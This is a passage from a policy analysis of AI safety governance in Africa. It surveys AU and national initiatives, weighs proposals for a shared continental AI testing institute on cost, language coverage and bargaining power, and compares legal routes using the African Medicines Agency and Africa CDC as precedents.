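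The AU describes safe and secure AI mostly in cybersecurity terms, as a system that keeps out unauthorised people, does not leak data, and lets operators find and isolate any breach quickly. By that description alone, a model that recommends the wrong malaria drug in Hausa could still count as safe. The strategy's list of threats is wider and includes disinformation, illegal surveillance and AI in military systems. The AU took part of the list from a British government paper on generative AI.

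The AU planned to designate its centres of excellence during the strategy's first phase, which covers 2025 and 2026. Segun and colleagues reported in August 2025 that the AU had appointed a group of experts to advise on AI's effects on peace, security and governance. They also recommended a yearly AU forum on AI safety, so the annual conference had probably not taken place by then. It is unclear whether the conference has begun since, or whether the AU has chosen the safety centre.

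Most of the other activity has been meetings and agreements. In November 2024, the AU and the OECD, a group of mainly rich countries, brought together participants from more than 30 countries, including 20 AU member states, in Cairo to discuss how to carry out the strategy. On 7 September 2026, the AU Commission signed an agreement with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, covering AI, cybersecurity and technical standards, iAfrica reports. This agreement could help with the standards the AU wants, but signing it did not produce any.

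In 2026 the Kofi Annan International Peacekeeping Training Centre in Accra began a Japanese-funded project to help members of the AU's Peace and Security Council coordinate their policies on AI and cybersecurity, according to allAfrica's *Kaiptc Launches Continental Ai Cyber Security Project*.

Yilma and Wodajo (2025), in *Strategy as Governance*, offer a reason why the strategy has led to few concrete measures. They argue that the AU wrote it mainly to present a common African position in UN negotiations on the Global Digital Compact, an agreement UN members adopted in September 2024. Their best evidence is a speech by Moussa Faki Mahamat, then chair of the AU Commission, who told ministers that the strategy and a companion document would serve as "advocacy instruments" in those talks.

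The speech is good evidence of what the AU wanted in July 2024. But the strategy has a five-year timetable, which would serve no purpose in a negotiation that ended two months later. A lack of money and authority may explain the slow progress just as well as the original motive does. The strategy's section on resources includes no budget figure, and the AU leaves final responsibility for carrying out the plan to its member states.

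The AU will review the strategy in 2027 and start its second phase, the core projects, in 2028. The review is the AU's next scheduled opportunity to take the conference and the safety centre into account.

In 2025, nearly all African governments signed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, which endorses an African AI Scientific Panel of experts from the continent and the diaspora. The panel would promote research on AI's risks, opportunities and social effects, and give policymakers evidence, much as the International AI Safety Report does for a wider group of countries. Yilma and Wodajo note that UN members had already agreed to create a global panel with a similar role. Segun and colleagues found little about safety in the rest of the declaration.

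### The Africa AI Council

The Africa AI Council belongs to Smart Africa, a digital development alliance that includes 42 African heads of state and government, the AU, the ITU and private companies. Smart Africa's board, chaired by Rwandan president Paul Kagame, set up the council. More than 400 people applied for its 15 places, according to 263Chat's *Minister Mavetera Joins New Africa AI Council as Continent Pushes Digital Ambitions* (2026).

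Seven of the Africa AI Council's 15 members are technology ministers, from Algeria, Chad, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Togo and Zimbabwe. The other eight are independent and include people from Google and Microsoft, according to TechnoMag's *Minister Mavetera Appointed To The Africa AI Council*. The council's job is to make recommendations on infrastructure, data, markets, talent, investment and governance. Safety would presumably come under governance, but the published mandate doesn't give the council a role in testing.

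The council does not appear to have published any recommendations by December 2026, though it may have advised governments privately. Its ministers can take a proposal directly to seven governments, which few research groups can do. The members from Google and Microsoft bring technical knowledge, but they would have a conflict of interest if the council oversaw tests of their companies' models. Rules for such conflicts could matter if the council hosts the expert group that Wiaterek and colleagues propose.

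On 1 December 2026, Smart Africa launched another group, the AI Leaders Collective, with the Digital Impact Alliance to turn the continent's AI priorities into results (Africapreneurs, *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective*, 2026).

The Samawati Collective started a different advisory council in October 2026 without government backing. Its six members include journalists and specialists in language technology and data. Capital FM reports that the council will commission research and publish its conclusions on whether AI in Africa serves the public. According to iAfrica's *New Continental Council to Scrutinise AI’s Impact on Democracy in Africa*, it will not regulate or run AI projects, and one of its first concerns is Kenya's 2027 election.

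### Research groups

The University of Cape Town and the Global Center on AI Governance opened the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security in the last week of September 2025. Canada's International Development Research Centre and Britain's foreign ministry support it through a joint programme. ITWeb's *UCT opens African hub to lead AI safety debates* (2025) reports that the Canadian funder counts the hub as one of 13 such laboratories worldwide.

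The hub plans to spend its first three years doing research, training people and influencing policy. Its partners include Masakhane, a network of researchers who work on African languages. iAfrica's *UK Backs New AI Projects in Africa* adds that the hub will publish its research openly and build tools that detect risks in several African languages. These tools would be its most direct contribution to testing, but the launch reports describe them only as plans.

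AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025) divides the hub's subject into safety (technical ways to make AI systems work reliably) and security (defending those systems against deliberate attack). Britain's AI Security Institute uses "security" more broadly, to include crimes and attacks that people commit with AI. A joint project would need to specify which meaning it was using.

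The hub is a university laboratory, not an AI safety institute, and the launch reports do not mention access to unreleased models. An official from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the British institute's parent ministry, spoke at the launch. That connection could make it easier to arrange joint tests.

In September 2024 the ILINA Program, an African research group, published an article in which G. Chege asks whether the AU's continental strategy contains concrete safety proposals or "high-tech hype". Segun and colleagues cite the article when they criticise the AU for giving little attention to technical measures, such as systems that detect misinformation, although the AU recognises disinformation as a risk in its strategy.

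Much of the published testing in African languages, including AfriGuard and the Hausa health study, has come from research teams with no official role. These teams already have test questions, native speakers and scoring methods that an institute would need. But a team can stop working when its grant ends, and no ministry has to read its results.

Some of the same people are involved in several of these efforts. Rachel Adams heads the Global Center on AI Governance, which publishes the Global Index and helped to found the Cape Town hub. She was also a lead drafter of the AU strategy and co-wrote Segun and colleagues' paper proposing an African safety institute. Jonathan Shock, another co-author, was interim director of the university's AI initiative when the hub opened. Such overlap is normal in a small field and probably helps the groups work together. It also means that the index, the strategy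 and the proposal are not independent judgements that Africa needs more safety work.

### National strategies and laws

National governments have mostly written strategies, and a few have begun to draft laws. In Kenya, a proposed Artificial Intelligence Bill would create an Office of the AI Commissioner and sort AI systems by risk, as the EU does. iAfrica's *Lawyers Hub and AFD Report Urges Africa-Europe Reset on AI Governance* (2026) reports a warning from France's development agency and the Lawyers Hub, a Nairobi policy organisation, that the bill will be credible only if the commissioner has proper funding from the first day. The government was still developing a separate AI policy in July 2026, when Orembo described herself as a member of its technical committee.

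A 2022 regulation gives the Ethiopian AI Institute a very wide role. The institute does research, develops and sells AI products, drafts policy and laws, helps the police with AI-related crime, and regulates AI research and development by private companies. A draft law from 2025 would ban some AI systems and add criminal penalties. Concentrating specialists in one place makes sense for a country with few of them, but an institute that sells its own products has a reason to be strict with competitors and lenient with itself. Ethiopia would therefore need someone else to test the institute's systems.

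A Moroccan bill would also create a regulator, though parliament had not passed it when Yilma and Wodajo wrote in 2025. Morocco's National Human Rights Council has called for "human rights by design", meaning that developers build protections into a system from the start.

In 2024, South Africa published a policy framework for comment, with a provisional section on safety and security that called for stronger cybersecurity and ways to identify and reduce AI risks. A fuller draft policy followed, but the government withdrew it in April 2026 after readers discovered AI-generated references in it, according to iAfrica's *Western Cape AI Cluster Launches as Province Moves Ahead on AI Ecosystem*. Mondaq's *AI Infrastructure Becomes Africa's Next Strategic Investment Battleground* (2026) reports that the government aims to have a revised version in January 2027. Until then, no adopted policy supports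 any new institution in the withdrawn draft.

Ghana has committed more money to its plans. When President John Mahama launched the national AI strategy on 24 April 2026, the government committed $250 million to a computing centre and $20 million to early implementation. *Ghana's Defining Pairing* (2026), an approving opinion article on MyJoyOnline, adds that the government also wants a trillion tokens of text in Ghanaian languages by 2030. The text and computers could support safety tests as well as new products. A Responsible AI Office will provide oversight, but it is modelled on Singapore's National AI Office and Britain's former Office for AI rather than on either country's AI safety institute.

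Nigeria has concentrated on building capacity through its National Centre for AI and Robotics and the Nigeria AI Scaling Hub, which in 2026 added shared computing infrastructure to help projects grow beyond the pilot stage. Rwanda's national policy calls for ethical and safety precautions and for guidelines on buying trustworthy AI, which could include a right to test it. Egypt's strategy covers training, the processing of Arabic and other human languages, and the use of AI in government. Neither Rwanda nor Egypt is known to have created a dedicated safety institute.

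Mozambique's draft strategy includes regulatory sandboxes, supervised settings where developers and regulators try out a system before wider use. According to The Independent's *Mozambique moves to govern AI as more African states build laws* (2026), officials want to use the sandboxes to find problems with safety, data use and performance in areas such as health and finance. A sandbox could reveal deployment risks that a test of the model alone would miss, but the regulator still needs people who can design the tests.

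Plans of this kind often appear before the institutions meant to carry them out are working. The Lawyers Hub report found that none of the bodies proposed in Zimbabwe's AI strategy was operating yet. Data protection has progressed further, and Africa has 39 working data protection authorities, up from fewer than ten in 2015. Where an AI system handles personal data, as in credit scoring or digital identity, these authorities may be able to act on a tester's findings before any new AI regulator opens.

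### New government institutes since August 2025

In August 2025 Segun and colleagues reported that no African country had a dedicated AI safety institute or office, but the Network's joint reports credit a Kenyan institute. Segun and colleagues probably knew about its work, since Stephanie Kasaon was a co-author, and did not consider it a dedicated institute. Kenya may also have built up its evaluation team afterwards.

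Namibia opened a National Artificial Intelligence Institute on 23 September 2026, but safety is not its purpose. Its four centres work on datasets, research and development, software, and innovation. iAfrica's *Namibia Opens National AI Institute Built Around Four Gaps* explains that these match weaknesses the government found in a 2025 assessment, including a shortage of data in Namibian languages. The datasets could later help testers. The government had not published a budget or staff numbers for the institute.

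The closest thing Africa has to a new government AI safety institute is in Eswatini. On 27 October 2026, the Eswatini Standards Authority and AICE Africa, an organisation that works on AI governance and training, launched an AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence in the capital, Mbabane. According to allAfrica, the authority provides leadership and expertise in standards, while AICE Africa provides technical work and training. No other African government is known to have opened a safety institute since August 2025, although a small unit inside a ministry could easily have gone unreported.

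The centre has started with the standards authority's own operations. The partners are developing EswasaOne, an AI platform that will help staff and users find information on standards and will handle certification and inspection paperwork. The project may make the authority more efficient and teach its staff how AI systems behave, but it is not safety testing.

Everything that would make the centre resemble a safety institute is still planned:

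- a laboratory to test AI systems with African languages, data and infrastructure in mind
- training for standards officers, auditors and regulators
- shared assessment methods and an African AI Standards Baseline Report, which The Standard describes as a guide for regulators and businesses
- certification of AI systems
- a summit in Mbabane in July 2027.

The partners acknowledge that certification depends on validated test methods, qualified staff and accreditation. The test methods may be the hardest of these to obtain. The partners plan to use two international standards, ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management systems and ISO/IEC 23894 on managing AI risk, but both cover how an organisation manages its AI and do not set performance requirements for particular models. A clinic could keep excellent records of its risks and still use a model that gives dangerous advice in siSwati, so the laboratory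 would have to develop or borrow tests of the model itself.

The centre also plans to help businesses adopt AI. If the same staff advise a company on its AI system and later certify it, they will be judging their own advice. The centre could avoid this by giving the two jobs to separate teams or by leaving certification to another body.

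## The arguments for and against a continental institute

Eswatini set up its centre by itself, although its partners hope to serve other countries too. Since late 2024, researchers have published four proposals for a body that many African countries would share. The proposals agree that Africa needs more capacity of its own to study AI risks, but differ over who should run the body and which AI systems it should test.

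### Four proposals

Timcke makes the broadest case for an institute in *Towards Tech Self-Determination* (December 2024). He sees it as a means of self-determination for societies that import almost all their digital technology. Its staff would examine AI models, supply chains, military and propaganda uses, racial bias, effects on artists, and who gains power when software makes decisions. Timcke accepts that African institutions struggle to study frontier models before release, but hopes local knowledge can partly make up for this. His article explains the institute's purpose but doesn't specify a host, budget or staff numbers.

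In May 2025, Wiaterek and colleagues proposed that the Africa AI Council start by convening a temporary working group of African specialists, who would agree on a regional position and could represent the Council abroad. A permanent task force would then check that models in use meet its safety standards and help governments set up national units, perhaps building on groups such as the ILINA Program and the MIND Institute at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg. As the national units matured and took over local testing, the task force would become a forum for exchanging methods.

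In August 2025, Segun and colleagues proposed a permanent, dedicated institute that would test AI models developed in Africa, research risks in the region and develop policy, with local teams for problems such as political manipulation. They also want it to obtain enough computing power to evaluate frontier models. Their plan separately includes an early warning system for deepfakes and coordinated disinformation, with benchmarks in at least 25 African languages. They leave open who would host the institute.

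In July 2026, Orembo proposed that the African Union host a regional institute, which would build on the AU's data policy framework and AI strategy. Her main concern is imported systems, including frontier models, because countries that can't test them depend on evidence from elsewhere. She also wants civil society groups involved, since they often hear of harm long before it appears in official reports.

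These four endorsements are not independent, since Timcke, Wiaterek and Abungu co-wrote the paper by Segun and colleagues, and Timcke and Orembo have both worked for Research ICT Africa. Some politicians also want a shared body, but with more power. At a security forum in Lomé in October 2025, Lassina Zerbo, a former prime minister of Burkina Faso, called for a continental agency that could set standards and act quickly when AI threatens security. TechTrendsKE's *There Is Momentum for an African AI Authority* adds that such an agency would need to vet high-risk uses and have emergency powers to coordinate the response to incidents. These roles would make it a regulator as well as a testing body.

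The disagreement over which systems to test has practical consequences. An institute that tests only African models can talk to their developers and probably get early access. But if Timcke is right that Africans mostly use imported technology, it would miss most of the systems that affect them. Some models are also hard to classify as local or imported, such as the Chinese model that Sunbird AI adapted in Uganda. An institute could avoid this problem by choosing systems based on how many people in its member countries use them and for what, regardless of where they were developed.

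### What sharing would save

The British institute costs about £66 million a year. If the AU's 55 member states split the cost of one that size equally, each would pay £1.2 million. Hardly any African government would spend £66 million a year on testing AI, so for many countries the realistic alternative to a shared institute is having none. Most of the apparent 98% saving over 55 separate institutes on the British scale, which would cost £3.6 billion a year, is therefore money that governments would not have spent anyway.

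Equal shares are unrealistic as well. A contribution of £1.2 million would cost about £10 per person in Seychelles, which has roughly 120,000 people, but only about half a penny per person in Nigeria, which has well over 200 million. If five of the largest economies instead paid half the budget between them, each would pay £6.6 million and the other 50 states would pay £660,000 on average. This would be easier on small countries but would give five governments much more influence.

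An African institute may not need as much money as Britain's, which funds cyber ranges, research grants and specialists whom AI companies also want to hire. Canada started its institute on an average of C$10 million (about £5.3 million) a year. Split equally among the African Union's 55 member states, that would be just under £100,000 each a year. But Canada could draw on well-funded universities, so an African institute with the same budget might achieve less.

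How much countries save by sharing depends on how much of the work they have in common. Suppose a test costs F to design and V to adapt and run in each country. If n countries work separately, they spend n(F + V). If they share the design, they spend F + nV, which saves (n − 1)F. With ten countries, a design cost of £500,000 and a local cost of £200,000, sharing reduces the total from £7 million to £2.5 million. If the design costs £100,000 and the local work £600,000, the total falls from £7 million to £6.1 million.

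Many of the tests African countries need are probably more like the second case. Clinicians have to check health advice against their own country's treatment guidelines, and a credit test needs data from local lenders. Some design work is already free, since AISI gives away Inspect, its testing software. Sharing would save the most on things that several African countries need and nobody abroad supplies, such as a question set in a widely spoken language, an automated judge checked in that language, or a secure laboratory for testing agents.

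### Specialists and languages

The shortage of specialists is a stronger argument for a shared institute than cost. A basic team of six might include two engineers, a security specialist, a statistician and two people to organise language and subject experts. Giving each of 55 countries such a team would take 330 people, whereas a single institute could start with 40. Specialists also do better work together, because a lone tester in a small ministry has nobody to check a scoring rule for mistakes.

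But recruiting the 40 could weaken the few teams that already do this work if a central institute hired Kenya's evaluators and the researchers behind AfriGuard. TechTrendsKE recommends fellowships, secondments and clear careers in public service to keep people from leaving for companies or foreign universities. Secondments would also help African teams that lose staff to the institute, since a specialist could spend two years at the shared laboratory and take the methods home.

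Wiaterek and colleagues argue that a regional task force could act sooner than individual countries. Other authors recommend timetables of 12 to 24 months or more for countries acting separately. So far, the regional approach has not proved faster. Twenty months after African leaders endorsed the Africa AI Council in April 2025, there was no public sign of the working group. A country that began a 24-month plan at the same time would have had four months left.

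Languages that cross borders somewhat strengthen the argument for sharing. People speak Hausa in Nigeria, Niger and several other countries, and Swahili across much of East Africa. One team could write a set of Hausa health questions for both Nigeria and Niger, though doctors would need to check the correct answers against each country's guidelines. The argument is weaker for languages with nearly all their speakers in one country, such as Malagasy. Capital FM's *Africa is racing to write AI rules, but who are they for?* lists Malagasy, Amharic, Swahili and Afrikaans as the only African languages that AI models cover consistently.

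Shared languages are a stronger reason for cooperation between neighbours than for a continental body, because a country like Tanzania gains little from a test in Hausa. Segun and colleagues also warn that technology companies could create new hierarchies among African languages by favouring the commercially useful ones. A continental institute could do the same if it chose languages by the number of member states where they are spoken. To avoid this, it might have to reserve some of its budget for languages that are important in only one country.

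### Bargaining power and a common voice

African governments would have more influence over AI developers if they negotiated together, but an institute cannot create that influence by itself. Its members would have to agree on a demand, such as a right to test any model that a ministry buys, and refuse separate deals with companies that reject it. A developer could undermine the agreement by offering one country a data centre or cheap access. Governments have good reasons to accept such offers. Segun and colleagues mention a $1 billion digital programme for Kenya that Microsoft announced in 2024.

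South Africa shows how hard it would be to keep the group together. According to iAfrica's *South Africa to Draft National AI Action Plan in 90 Days*, President Cyril Ramaphosa ended a week-long visit to Silicon Valley in November 2026 by promising a plan that includes access to frontier models for the country's universities, researchers and start-ups. Two months earlier he had proposed that BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, create an international mechanism for the independent scientific evaluation of AI. iAfrica's *Ramaphosa Proposes BRICS Mechanism for Independent Scientific Evaluation of AI* notes that BRICS also includes Egypt and Ethiopia. A BRICS mechanism could give South Africa, Egypt and Ethiopia powerful partners, but it would leave out most of Africa and might compete with an AU institute for the three countries' money and attention.

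Supporters of a continental institute also want Africa to take common positions in international discussions. Kenya is still the only African member of the Network, which strengthens their case. But African governments already coordinate in other forums without an institute. The AU Commission gathered African ambassadors in Geneva on 7 September 2026 to align their positions in negotiations on digital technology and AI, according to the iAfrica opinion article *Africa’s AI Push Needs Authority Limits for Autonomous Agents*.

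Africa already has seats on some international AI bodies. In *Another Commission for Global AI Governance. How Can It Deliver for Africa?*, Munga (2026) describes a crowded field of such bodies with overlapping agendas. Rwanda's president co-chairs the newest, a 40-member commission of the International Telecommunication Union, and Africa has the largest group of policymakers on it. But African delegates often lack their own test results. Orembo writes that Africa needs institutions that can produce evidence as well as a seat at the table. An institute could give diplomats that evidence and leave the negotiating to them. If it had to clear every finding with 55 governments to present a single African position, it would publish very little.

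### Money and duplicated tests

About 600 million Africans have no electricity. A government with a small budget could reasonably put power lines, teachers or vaccines ahead of AI testing, especially where few people use AI. No one appears to have published this argument against a safety institute specifically. The closest published argument is in the Institute for Security Studies' *Infrastructure a must to boost Africa’s artificial intelligence sovereignty* (2026), which presents investment in power, connectivity and computing as a condition for Africa's ambitions to govern AI. It puts the continent's infrastructure needs at $130–170 billion a year, compared with current investment of $80 billion.

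The shortfall is $50–90 billion a year. An institute with Britain's budget would cost about $88 million a year, or 0.1–0.2% of that, so redirecting the money would barely affect the power supply. A fairer comparison is with other ways of protecting people from harmful AI, since even a small sum can be badly spent. Divided among Africa's 39 working data protection authorities, $88 million would give each about $2.3 million a year. These authorities have legal powers that a safety institute would probably lack.

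Supporters can reply that those authorities need test results to act on, and that weak infrastructure makes testing more necessary. Clinics with poor internet connections have to use small models that run offline, and these models gave the most dangerous answers in Hausa. This is a good reason to pay for some testing, though not for an institute the size of Britain's. Donors might cover part of the cost. The Lawyers Hub and France's development agency have proposed a $200 million fund for AI governance in Africa. iAfrica reports that the fund would run for five years, which averages $40 million a year, but it would have to pay for much more than testing.

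A more technical worry is that an African institute would duplicate existing work. British and American specialists already test whether frontier models can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and they have better access to the models and more computing power than an African institute is likely to have. Repeating those tests in Africa would add little, because a power station in Lagos faces much the same AI-assisted attacks as one in Leeds. Araujo and colleagues also worried about duplication, but saw regional institutes as one way to avoid it.

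This objection is strong against the most ambitious part of Segun and colleagues' plan, which is to evaluate frontier models. They report that Africa has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers, and those machines have other users. The objection does not apply to testing imported models in African languages, which foreign institutes seldom do. Even for frontier risks, African governments might want to repeat a few foreign tests on open-weight models so that their own staff could judge how far to trust published results. After Britain's access problems in 2026, these governments also shouldn't assume that foreign results will always be available.

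### Slow bodies and powerful members

Continental organisations need many governments to agree, and AI changes within months. TechTrendsKE describes a scenario in which an AU-backed institute with authority over standards moves so slowly that it becomes irrelevant. The AU's apparent lack of progress on its planned safety centre gives this fear some support.

National governments can be just as slow. South Africa's cabinet formally approved the withdrawal of the country's draft AI policy in June 2026 (SAnews, *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy*, 2026). It will not consider a new draft before March 2027, according to *South Africans Won't See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* (Whitehead, 2026). On 17 November, officials due to brief a parliamentary committee on the redraft told it that they had no mandate to do so.

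The delay depends partly on how many decisions need political approval. Governments could agree once on an institute's remit and multi-year budget, then let its staff choose the tests. TechTrendsKE also warns of the opposite outcome, a soft, donor-funded body that issues advice it can't enforce. That is close to normal for a safety institute, though it would be a failure for a regulator.

Dominance by a few states or donors is harder to prevent. The host country would supply many of the staff, and the largest contributors could threaten to leave. Donors can shape the work by funding some subjects and not others, even if they never interfere in any result. TechTrendsKE warns that narrow interests could capture a continental regulator, and Timcke warns that companies could use an institute to make their products look legitimate.

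National institutes would have similar problems. The International Science Council's *Kenya AI* (2026) reports that foreign grants and multinational companies provide most of the money for AI research in Kenya. A shared institute might be safer if no single funder paid for most of it and its board represented all the regions. The AU's advisory group on AI, peace and security has this kind of regional representation, with one member from each of the five regions.

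Some governments may also want to stop testers from examining certain subjects. Tombe and Kilungu (2026), in *Priorities for Africa*, accuse the Kenyan state of using AI-generated content against the 2024 tax protests. They describe networks of new accounts that spread pro-government messages with AI-generated images. This evidence does not prove who paid for the accounts, but a Kenyan institute would find that question very awkward to investigate. A continental institute would be less exposed to pressure from Nairobi, but several governments with the same worry could agree to exclude surveillance and propaganda from its remit.

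### Different countries, different starting points

A priority list that suits all 55 AU members could be too vague to guide anyone's work. Egypt, Nigeria and São Tomé and Príncipe, for example, have little in common as users of AI. South Africa and the countries of North Africa have 65% of the continent's power system but less than 20% of its people, according to the Institute for Security Studies. Only six African countries had standalone national AI strategies when the AU adopted its own in July 2024.

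Governments are also choosing different ways to oversee AI. TechCabal's *South Africa chose flexibility over control in its new AI policy* (2026) reports that Nigeria and Kenya are moving towards central agencies, while South Africa's draft avoided a single powerful regulator. The same test report would therefore go to a central AI agency in one country and to a health or banking regulator in another, and each might need it in a different form.

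No published author appears to argue that these differences rule out a shared institute. Orembo stresses them but concludes that sophisticated testing bodies in every country are "unlikely to be feasible" and that regional cooperation is more realistic. Her reasoning is sound for laboratories and engineers, but the differences still matter when deciding how much risk is acceptable. An institute could handle them by publishing error rates and letting each country set its own limit. For example, a ministry with no other source of medical advice for remote villages might accept a model that a richer neighbour would reject.

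Perhaps a single country should start instead. A national institute has to satisfy only one government, can use existing laws and knows which systems its ministries plan to buy. Kenya already takes part in the Network's tests, and its communications regulator has a sandbox for supervising new AI applications. Tombe and Kilungu recommend national oversight mechanisms, although they see AU frameworks as supporting them.

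South Africa's withdrawn draft AI policy would have created a National AI Safety Institute, along with an AI commission or office, an ethics board, a regulator and an ombudsperson, according to the law firm Bowmans. In *South Africa’s draft AI policy is a bureaucrat’s dream*, McLeod (2026) counted seven new institutions. In November a parliamentary researcher, Khanyisani Xulu, suggested a forum of existing regulators instead of a new regulator, according to iAfrica's *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*. His paper is a starting point for the committee and does not represent its agreed position. A forum would be cheaper, but its members would still need someone to run safety tests.

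Small countries can also end up with too many institutions. Namibia has about three million people, and its new AI institute joins a research commission, a university accelerator, a private institute and a national AI council. iAfrica questions whether existing organisations will treat it as a hub or a competitor.

Standards bodies offer another way to start, because they already certify products and employ inspectors. The head of Eswatini's standards authority plans to change the authority's own operations first, then extend its expertise to institutions across the continent, according to The Standard's *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre*. Starting small lets staff learn on low-risk systems, but the Eswatini centre still has to build the laboratory that would test AI models.

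Starting with national institutes would do least for the countries with the fewest specialists. If Kenya, South Africa, Nigeria and Egypt each built an institute, Chad and Malawi would still have none, although they could use any tests the four published. Wiaterek and colleagues propose both kinds of body, with the regional one helping to create the national ones. Their plan depends on a strong task force later giving up most of its work, which organisations rarely do willingly.

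### Four options compared

The table compares a single institute, a small hub with national nodes, several separate national institutes, and reliance on foreign ones. A node is a team in one country that runs or scores tests by common rules. The entries are judgements, since nobody has tried the first two options in Africa.

| Criterion | One institute | Hub with national nodes | Several national institutes | Foreign institutes |
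|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | One laboratory, with costs shared | Small central laboratory plus local staff | Each country pays for its own laboratory | Lowest |
| Local languages and conditions | Strong near the host, weaker elsewhere | Strong wherever a node works | Strong in a few countries | Weak unless Africans write the tests |
| Time to first results | Slow if many governments must agree | Fairly quick if existing teams become nodes | Quickest in Kenya, very slow in some countries | Immediate for published results |
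| Access to closed models | Good bargaining position if members stay united | The same, if the hub negotiates for all | Each country negotiates alone | Early access stays abroad |
| Main outside influence | Host and largest contributors | Funders of the hub and of each node | Each national government and its donors | Foreign governments and developers |
| If a major funder leaves | The whole institute may close | Some nodes can continue | Other countries carry on | Results may stop without notice |

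TechTrendsKE favours a light central hub with regional technical nodes, although its proposal is for a regulator. Most African governments now rely on foreign institutes alone, though no one appears to have published a case for doing so. Any African institute would probably still need foreign institutes for early warning about unreleased models.

A hub with nodes would suit the tests that Africa most lacks. If ministries in Nigeria and Niger both wanted a health-advice model that works in Hausa, the hub could write the scoring rules, run the model and analyse the results. Clinicians at a node in each country would score the answers against their own national guidelines. Niger could then take part without AI engineers, and the hub would not have to employ Hausa-speaking doctors. But the hub would have to train and check the scorers, because if the two nodes disagreed as much as the raters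 in the earlier Hausa study, they could not compare their results.

The weakness of this option is that a government can agree to host a node and then give it no staff. If only Kenya and two or three other countries paid for working teams, the hub would amount to a few national institutes with a shared library of tests. That would still be useful, and those countries could set it up by a simple agreement without waiting for the AU. A single institute makes more sense for work that requires secure facilities, such as testing cyber agents, because only one site would need those facilities.

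## Where a continental institute could sit in law

An institute's legal form determines who can sign a contract with an AI developer, who can dismiss the director and how many governments have to act before work starts. The AU has set up two continental health bodies by different legal routes in the past decade. The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC) opened a year after heads of state adopted its founding text, while the African Medicines Agency took almost seven years.

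Heads of state and government make up the AU's Assembly, and foreign ministers make up its Executive Council. Committees of ministers cover subjects such as health, and the Commission is the permanent secretariat. The Assembly can create a body by adopting a statute. It can also adopt a treaty, which binds only the states that ratify it by formally accepting it under their own law.

| Host | Who must approve | Likely time to first work | Answers to | Contracts and confidential material |
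|---|---|---|---|---|
| AU agency created by treaty | Ministers, the Assembly, then a set number of states | Almost seven years after adoption | Ministers of the states that joined | Signs in its own name; treaty can set secrecy rules |
| Body created by Assembly decision | Ministers and the Assembly | About a year after adoption | The Commission, unless made autonomous | Signs under AU rules |
| Unit of the Commission or the AU's development agency | Leaders of the host, who must find a budget | Months to a year | The host | Host signs and is responsible for leaks |
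| Smart Africa programme | Smart Africa's board | Months to a year | The board and funders | Legal capacity and secrecy rules need checking |
| University or research consortium | The university and funders | Months | The university and funders | University signs under national law |
| National institute serving neighbours | Its government, then each neighbour | Months if the institute exists | Its government | Institute or ministry signs under national law |

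The times for the first two hosts come from the health bodies. The others are estimates.

### An agency created by treaty

The African Medicines Agency (AMA) coordinates the work of national medicines regulators. The Executive Council endorsed the idea of a single continental body in 2015, according to *The African Medicines Agency* (Ismail, Darko and colleagues, 2026), a review co-written by the agency's head. Health ministers unanimously approved the treaty to establish the agency in May 2018 (Health Policy Watch, *African Health Ministers Green Light Treaty for Establishment Of African Medicines Agency*), and the Assembly adopted it on 11 February 2019.

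The treaty then needed 15 ratifications. Governments usually sign a treaty, ratify it at home and deposit a document with the AU Commission to prove it. The African Union's *List of Countries Which Have Signed, Ratified/Acceded to the Treaty* (2023) shows that Cameroon signed in December 2020, ratified in September 2021 and deposited its document on 5 October 2021. This was the 15th deposit, and the treaty entered into force on 5 November 2021, almost 33 months after its adoption. In *Opening Statement* (2026), a speech she gave as the AU's health commissioner, Twum-Amoah called this "record time".

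An AU official said in Devex's *African Union needs more country support to launch the African Medicines Agency* that the pandemic slowed ratification because governments were preoccupied with Covid. Ratification took 33 of the 80 months between the treaty's adoption and the start of full operations, and getting the agency ready took the rest. The AU planned to invite bids for the headquarters only once enough countries had ratified. The Kigali headquarters opened in November 2024, the first director-general took office in 2025, and full operations began that October, according to Ghana News Agency's *African Medicines Agency begins full operations* (2025).

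Health Policy Watch's *Thirty-nine of the AU’s 55 Member States Are Now Aligned* counts 33 ratifications of the African Medicines Agency treaty, two more than in February 2026, with Kenya and Cape Verde among the latest. Sixteen countries have neither signed nor ratified it. The agency's head, Delese Mimi Darko, warned in ENA's *AMA Urges All 55 AU Member States to Ratify Treaty* (2026) that fewer than 35 ratifications would limit the agency's reach, although countries outside the treaty can take part in its technical work.

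The Malabo Convention, the AU's treaty on cyber security and data protection, took much longer to enter into force. The AU adopted it in June 2014, three years after drafting began. It took effect on 8 June 2023, 30 days after Mauritania deposited the 15th ratification, according to EU Cyber Direct's *Africa's cybersecurity treaty enters into force*. Some of the delay was clerical, as when Cape Verde ratified in November 2020 but deposited its document only in February 2022 (African Union, 2024). A treaty for an AI institute would probably take less time. The convention provides a framework for national laws on cybercrime and personal data, and a treaty that only set up a testing body would require less of governments.

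A treaty agency takes time to set up, but it has its own legal personality. The African Union's *Draft Treaty for the Establishment of the African Medicines Agency* (2017) gave the AMA the capacity to make agreements, own property and go to court. In April 2026 the AMA signed a memorandum with U.S. Pharmacopeia, an American standards organisation, as BioSpace's *The African Medicines Agency and U.S. Pharmacopeia Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2026) reports. Such a memorandum is a weaker commitment than a contract for access to an unreleased model, but the AMA could sign it directly.

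The 2017 draft also committed the agency both to confidentiality in all its operations and to "unimpeded information exchange" with member states. An AI institute would have to decide which commitment takes priority, because a company would want to know, before sharing an unreleased model, whether 33 governments could read the test results.

### A body created by the Assembly

Heads of state called for Africa CDC at a summit in July 2013. In January 2014 the Assembly asked the Commission for a report on the legal, structural and financial implications. That September, during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the Executive Council asked for the new body to be working by mid-2015. The Assembly adopted the body's statute in January 2016, and the body opened in January 2017, according to Africa CDC. This was about 18 months after the target date, and the epidemic was already over.

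The Africa CDC was set up far more quickly than the African Medicines Agency, mainly because no country had to ratify the Africa CDC's statute. The African Union's *Statute of the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention* took effect "upon its adoption by the Assembly". An AI institute's statute would need the same clause to avoid ratification.

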